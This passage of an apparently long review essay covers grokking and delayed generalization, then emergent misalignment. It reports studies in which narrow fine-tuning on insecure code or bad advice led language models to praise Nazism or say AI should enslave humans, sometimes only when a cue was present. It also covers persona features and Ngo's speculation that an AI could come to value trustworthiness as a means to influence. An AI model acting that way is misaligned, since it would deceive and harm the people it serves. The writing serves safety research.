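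The size of the weights is probably not the whole cause. *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) describes the correlation between weight size and grokking as widely observed but the causal relationship as unclear. Varma and colleagues think that in arithmetic tasks something other than large starting weights makes the general circuit slow to develop. Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation*, found that the weights grow first, and the network's internal activity then concentrates in fewer directions before the network generalizes. Weight growth alone did not lead to generalization.

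Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023), in *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, found delayed generalization even in linear regression, the standard method of fitting a straight line to data. The usual squared error in linear regression has a single valley, so a barrier between two states can't cause the delay. Ersoy and Wiesner themselves suspect that "grokking" covers several mechanisms that look alike. They also mention that Zhang and colleagues found no barrier in grokking and compared it to the slow settling of glass.

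In modular addition, the best evidence so far favours gradual growth of the general circuit, with unresolved signs that a network's history also matters.

### Delayed generalization in language models

Small networks train on the same few thousand examples thousands of times. A large language model learns to predict the next word from an enormous collection of text, and usually trains on most of it only once. So it is unclear whether anything like grokking should occur in language models, or even what would count as a test example.

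Li, Fan and Zhou (2025), in *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, studied ten copies of OLMoE, a language model with 7 billion weights, saved during its training. They counted a passage as memorized once the model's loss on it was low and stayed low, and compared when the model memorized passages with its results on tests of mathematics, programming, common sense and specialist knowledge. They found no single moment at which the model generalized. It reached low loss on different kinds of text at different times, and its answers to related questions improved later, with a longer lag for mathematics and programming.

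Li and colleagues' most striking graphs, in which accuracy on groups of questions leaps after a plateau, are weaker evidence than they look. The researchers grouped the questions by the copy from which the model's answers stayed right. Every question in a group was therefore wrong in the copy just before, so the group's accuracy had to rise from 0 to 100% at that point, however gradual the underlying change. Ten copies are also too few to tell a jump from a fast rise. Independently of this grouping, the model's internal processing of different passages became more similar after the loss on them had levelled off. This resembles the hidden progress in modular addition, although nobody has identified the method the model was developing.

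Muckatira, Shivagunde and colleagues (2026), in *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models*, separated training and test examples more clearly. They used pairs of sentences that differ in one grammatical point, such as "the cats sleep" and "the cats sleeps", and found the shortest phrase that contains the difference. If that phrase had occurred in the training text, the pair counted as a training example, and otherwise as a test example. For five grammatical rules, the model learned to handle phrases from the training text before it could handle new ones. This lag shows that a model can learn a rule later than its examples, but not that the model learned the rule suddenly or would not easily lose it.

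## Narrow training that changes a language model's general conduct

The networks that learn addition generalize within one task, but in emergent misalignment, a language model generalizes much further than its trainers intend. Its general conduct changes, so this is the machine case closest to a change of values.

### Six thousand pieces of insecure code

In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley et al. fine-tuned OpenAI's language model GPT-4o; that is, they trained the finished model further on a small new data set of 6,000 requests for programming help. Every answer was code with a security hole that the answer did not mention.

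The journal version, *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026), reports that the fine-tuned model wrote insecure code for more than 80% of new requests, as expected, but also gave harmful answers to ordinary questions. On eight prompts, such as a complaint of boredom or a question about what it would do as ruler of the world, 20% of its answers were misaligned, compared with none from the original GPT-4o. Some praised Nazi ideology or said that AI should enslave humans. The rate was about 50% for the later GPT-4.1 and close to zero for weaker models. The researchers chose the prompts and another language model judged the answers, so these percentages do not show how often such a model would misbehave in everyday use.

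Three controls narrowed down the cause. Models trained on secure code did not become broadly misaligned, nor did models trained on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it, for example to teach a class. Models trained to comply with harmful requests did so, but they did not volunteer harmful answers to harmless questions. The insecure-code models, by contrast, still refused most openly harmful requests. Betley and colleagues therefore suggest that the apparent intent behind the answers matters, not just their content.

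The teaching control now looks weaker, because Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) found in *Conditional misalignment* that GPT-4.1 models trained on the classroom version do give misaligned answers if the question mentions an educational purpose. The benign reason had limited when the harmful conduct appeared but had not prevented it.

Other researchers produced the effect with bad medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless advice on extreme sports, so it does not depend on code. It also appeared in a model that had only learned to predict text, so it does not depend on safety training either. But some of it may come from losing earlier training. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on people's answers to chemistry questions from an online forum. The worst-rated answers caused more misalignment, but the best-rated ones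 also caused some.

### What jumped and what rose gradually

Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) reproduced the effect in much smaller models by leaving the original weights fixed and training a tiny add-on. *An Emergent Mirage* (Rao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) reports that Turner's team identified a sharp transition between aligned and misaligned regimes. The evidence included a sudden turn in the direction the add-on's weights were moving.

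To detect such a turn, researchers subtract the weights at one training step from the weights five steps earlier and from those five steps later, then calculate the cosine of the angle between the two differences. The cosine is −1 if the weights are moving in a straight line, 0 if they turn at a right angle and +1 if they go back the way they came.

Rao and colleagues repeated this by training Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, an open model with 14 billion weights, on risky financial advice. The cosine spiked at about step 200, but the spike did not coincide with the rise in misaligned answers or recur when they misaligned the model again. A sudden turn in the weights is therefore poor evidence of a sudden change in conduct, at least in this model.

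Direct measurements show misaligned conduct rising gradually. Betley and colleagues tested copies of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model every 10 training steps, measuring the probability that the model gave to misaligned choices. This graded score avoids the artificial jumps of right-or-wrong scoring. During the first 40 steps, the probability changed quickly in models trained on either insecure or secure code. After that, it kept rising steadily in the insecure-code models and levelled off or fell in the secure-code models. The two groups' skill at writing insecure code had begun to diverge earlier.

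Zhang and colleagues usually found that misalignment rose by roughly the same amount each time the training loss halved. They also looked for a second valley in the loss, where a model would fit the bad examples equally well but behave better elsewhere. They repeatedly raised and lowered the size of the training steps, because large steps can carry the weights out of a valley. No run behaved much better than another with a similar or higher loss. The runs may all have ended in one valley, or in several that produce the same misconduct.

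The change in conduct is closer to a jump when researchers vary the proportion of bad examples. Dubiński and colleagues mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations in the training data, then asked the models the same questions with and without an instruction to write the answer as a Python string.

| Misaligned answers | 20% insecure code | 90% insecure code |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, plain questions | below 0.4% | below 0.4% |
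| GPT-4o, answer as Python string | 22.3% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4.1, plain questions | below 2.1% | below 2.1% |
| GPT-4.1, answer as Python string | 31.2% | 43.3% |

With the Python instruction, the model already showed most of the harmful conduct at 20%. On the plain questions, it showed almost none at 90% and a great deal at 100%, so a researcher who asked only those might wrongly conclude that the model acquired the conduct near the end.

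Averages can also hide thresholds. On some individual questions, misalignment appeared abruptly above a certain share of insecure code. On others, it peaked at an intermediate share and then declined by more than noise would explain.

### A persona inside the model

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) examined GPT-4o's activations, the numbers that pass between its layers as it processes text, to find out why training on bad code affects a model's advice about boredom. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations down into many features, each of which ideally represents one recognizable property of the text.

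They compared the activity of 2.1 million features before and after fine-tuning on bad examples, and kept the 1,000 with the most interesting increases. Then they steered the model, which means adding a multiple of a feature's direction to the activations while the model writes. They looked for features that made the original GPT-4o misaligned when added and made the misaligned models behave better when subtracted.

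Ten features stood out. The strongest, which Wang and colleagues call the "toxic persona", is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. The increase in its activity separated every misaligned model from every aligned one in their set. They propose that a model learns many kinds of character from the text it first trains on. In their account, fine-tuning on bad answers strengthens the characters who would give such answers, and the model also takes on the rest of those characters' conduct.

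Several findings support this account. The same feature responded to bad health advice, bad car maintenance advice and insecure code. Training by reward also caused misalignment, although a reward only scores the model's output and gives it no harmful text to copy. This suggests that the training draws on something already in the model. Zhang and colleagues found that a model's activations on the questions alone, recorded before fine-tuning, predicted 20–50% of the variation in how badly it answered them afterward.

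But a single feature does not explain all the misconduct. Several of the ten features concern sarcasm or satire, and steering with different features produced different kinds of misconduct. The toxic persona feature, for example, led to more illegal suggestions but not more factual errors. Training on each bad data set also produced its own mixture of misconduct, and none of these mixtures matched the effect of any single feature.

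In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), training on risky financial advice raised the share of misaligned answers from Llama-3.3-70B, another open model, from 0% to 40.7%. Steering the model towards honesty, along a direction taken from it before that training, lowered the share to between 20.8% and 24.2%. The honesty direction therefore still affected the model's answers after the training, but steering along it removed only about half of the misaligned ones.

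This mechanism resembles the hidden attitude of the traditional theory more than the attitude network, because changing one internal feature changes many answers at once.

### How easily the change reverses

Wang and colleagues took a GPT-4o model that had become misaligned after training on 6,000 bad examples and continued training it on correct ones. After 35 steps of four examples each, 140 in total, the share of misaligned answers had fallen to about 0.1% with secure code and to 0.5% with correct health advice.

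Such an easy reversal would be surprising if the change showed hysteresis. However, the number of examples in each round of training does not measure how strongly that round affected the model. The first 6,000 may have been far more than were needed to cause the change, and the good examples may have been easy to learn because the model had practised such answers for much longer.

A result that looked like strong hysteresis came from a flaw in the data. Rao and colleagues trained their Qwen model on bad financial advice, then good advice, then bad advice again. It recovered after only 40 good examples and stayed aligned through the second round of bad ones. But the good answers were much longer than the bad ones. When the researchers matched the lengths, the rapid recovery largely disappeared, and the bad advice misaligned the model again. They tested only one model, so their finding does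 not refute the quick recovery of GPT-4o, but it shows that the speed of recovery may depend on features of the examples, such as length, that are unrelated to right and wrong.

Corrective training also does not have to target the particular lesson that caused the harm. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) combined 12 misaligning data sets with 12 corrective ones. In three open models, most of the corrective sets left misalignment low, whichever data set had caused it.

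Recovered models still differ from models that never trained on bad examples. Dubiński and colleagues took models trained on insecure code and trained them further on up to 10,000 examples of helpful, honest conversation. The models then passed the standard tests but could still give misaligned answers when the prompt contained cues related to code. Wang and colleagues found that a model corrected with health advice still wrote more insecure code than one corrected with secure code, and that some kinds of misconduct had not returned to their original level after 180 training steps.

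In *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026), earlier fine-tuning also made a model return to alignment faster when it was trained on the same kind of data again. Similarly, when learning changes the links in a network model, a second cycle of pressure is expected to have different switching points from the first.

None of this shows that a model can have two stable states under the same conditions. A direct test would continue training both the original model and a misaligned one on the same fixed mixture, say 60% bad examples. A lasting difference in their conduct would be hysteresis. If they ended up behaving alike, their different histories would have affected only how fast they got there.

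*The Viscosity of Logic* (2026) comes closer to such a test. It varied the strength of preference training, which teaches a model to favour one answer over another, in models with about 7 billion weights. Some results jumped, and some depended on the path by which the training reached a given strength. But the paper measured logic rather than values, and the sharp jump in logic appeared in only one of the three models, Mistral-7B. The paper claims only these patterns and uses the language of physics only to organize them.

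### Sudden shifts within a prompt

Fine-tuning changes a language model's weights, but the model's behaviour can also change while its weights stay fixed. If a prompt contains examples of questions and answers, the model tends to continue in the same manner. This tendency, called in-context learning, is the closest machine parallel to settling.

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, used questionnaires to study how examples in a prompt change a model's answers. Each yes-or-no question asked whether the model would say a given statement. The prompt began with up to 128 answers that fitted a particular personality, such as a narcissist or someone who thinks life has no meaning. With a few examples, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct kept to its usual answers. As the number of examples grew, its answers shifted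 quickly to the new personality and then levelled off.

Bigelow and colleagues treat the examples as evidence for one of two hypotheses, that the target personality applies or that it does not. Writing s for the strength of any steering, their equation is

log odds = a·s + b + γN^(1−α)

The log odds are the natural logarithm of the probability of the target personality divided by the probability of its absence. Here b is the model's starting tendency, N is the number of examples, γ is the weight of the evidence, and α makes each further example count for less. Steering shifts the log odds by a·s whatever the prompt contains. The probability of an answer that fits the personality is then

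1 / (1 + e^(−log odds))

The shift is halfway when the log odds reach zero, at

N* = (−(a·s + b)/γ)^(1/(1−α))

For example, suppose b is −6, γ is 1 and α is 0.5, so the evidence grows with the square root of N. The halfway point is 6² = 36 examples. Steering that adds 2 to the log odds lowers the halfway point to 4² = 16 examples.

| Examples in the prompt | 0 | 4 | 16 | 36 | 64 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
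| No steering | 0.2% | 2% | 12% | 50% | 88% | 98% |
| Steering adds 2 | 2% | 12% | 50% | 88% | 98% | 99.8% |

In a prompt with 16 examples, a modest amount of steering therefore raises the probability from 12% to 50%. Bigelow and colleagues fitted the four constants to part of their data and predicted the rest. The correlation between predicted and actual values was 0.98 for the model's probabilities and 0.97 for the halfway points.

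Bigelow and colleagues' equation gives exactly one probability for each combination of examples and steering, whatever came before, so it has no second stable state even though the shift is steep. The averaged attitude equation, m = tanh(β(Jm + h)), can have two stable solutions because the attitude m appears on both sides. Without links between beliefs, J is zero and the log odds of holding a belief are 2βh, which rise in proportion to the evidence. Bigelow and colleagues' equation has this form, so it corresponds to a person whose beliefs are not linked.

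The good fit is evidence for a fast change rather than a jump. However, the equation describes behaviour averaged over many prompts, which could hide jumps at different points in individual prompts. The experiments also did not test whether the change reverses, because every example favoured the target personality. Researchers could test this by following 40 examples of one personality with 40 of its opposite, then swapping the order. Under the theory behind the equation, the order would make no difference because only the number of examples on each side matters. With hysteresis, the personality shown first would keep an advantage. If the model gave more weight to recent text, the personality shown second would have the advantage.

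The model might behave differently in longer conversations, because its own replies stay in the prompt. If each reply acts as a further example, an initial tendency could reinforce itself, as linked beliefs reinforce one another. The questionnaires do not test this conjecture.

### Could values reorganize as beliefs do?

In *Value systematization*, Richard Ngo (2023) proposes a mechanism that might reorganize an AI system's values more deeply. He defines value systematization as learning to treat existing values as special cases of simpler and broader ones, and sums it up as "grokking values". He considers it the most plausible way for future systems to acquire broad goals that their developers did not intend.

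Scientists repeatedly replace a collection of separate beliefs with a simpler theory that covers them, as when general relativity absorbed Newton's mechanics. Ngo thinks neural networks may do something similar, because training favours simple solutions that generalize well, and he cites grokking as the closest example.

He then extends this from beliefs to values. Some people start with many moral intuitions and come to care mainly about maximizing welfare, so they value honesty only when it is useful. A simpler set of values covers new cases and settles conflicts, but it may discard things the person cared about. Ngo calls the opposing tendency to preserve existing values "conservatism".

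In the last step, an AI system that has learned to value emotional connections with people and appearing trustworthy might come to treat both as ways of gaining influence. Ngo also gives examples of good outcomes, such as general benevolence. He fears that developers could not predict which simplification a system would arrive at, or easily detect it.

One reader objected in the replies to the essay that people mostly systematize their values through deliberate moral philosophy, so human examples are little guide to what a training algorithm does. The reader also argued that an agent that values three things has no reason to replace them with a fourth that summarizes them. It could use the summary as a shortcut and still check its plans against the original three. The reader thinks that people lose their original values because human values drift, and that an ideal agent would not lose them.

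Ngo answered that the original values do not stay fixed while the agent looks for a summary. Before Darwin, people had a vague idea that animals suited their surroundings, and the theory of evolution changed what that idea meant. Similarly, someone with rules against lying and against causing harm may have no settled answer when the rules conflict. Adopting a simpler principle settles the conflict but also changes the rules. The critic replied that people in such conflicts do eventually choose, so they must already weigh one rule against the other. Ngo disagreed that this describes people who live by rules, because their judgments often contradict each other. For example, many would pull a lever to divert a runaway trolley but would not push a person in front of it.

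The exchange does not settle the central premise. An agent could remove contradictions among its rules by adding exceptions, which would make its values more complicated. Ngo himself notes that people rarely systematize their tastes in food, and that AI systems may simplify their values less than people do because they can store more. He also describes an opposite process, value concretization, in which a broad value such as acquiring resources narrows to acquiring money because money was the only resource that mattered in training.

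The experiments support some of these premises. Training on modular addition can replace many memorized answers with one compact method. In emergent misalignment, training on narrow examples changes a model's conduct broadly. Zhang and colleagues cite Soligo and colleagues (2026), who found that training produces general misalignment more easily than misconduct confined to one topic. The persona features also suggest that a single internal property can govern conduct in many areas.

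Experiments on emergent misalignment do not support systematization, the step in which a model comes to treat its old values as special cases of a new one. The narrow training strengthens a character that the model probably acquired from its original training text, and this character displaces the earlier good conduct. The good conduct is not derived from the new character, and a little more training restores most of it. Dubiński and colleagues' experiments also count against systematization, because their models behave well or badly depending on whether a prompt resembles the training data. A model with one overarching value should behave more consistently.

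Ngo's argument also does not require a sudden change. He expects the shift could be fairly continuous, though he suggests an unfamiliar situation might set it off. To test the argument's central step, researchers could teach a model several separate rules that one simpler principle explains, then see how it handles cases where the principle and a rule disagree. If its answers on all the rules moved towards the principle together during further training, that would be evidence of values reorganizing. Researchers could compare copies of the model saved during training to see whether the answers moved all at once or over many steps.
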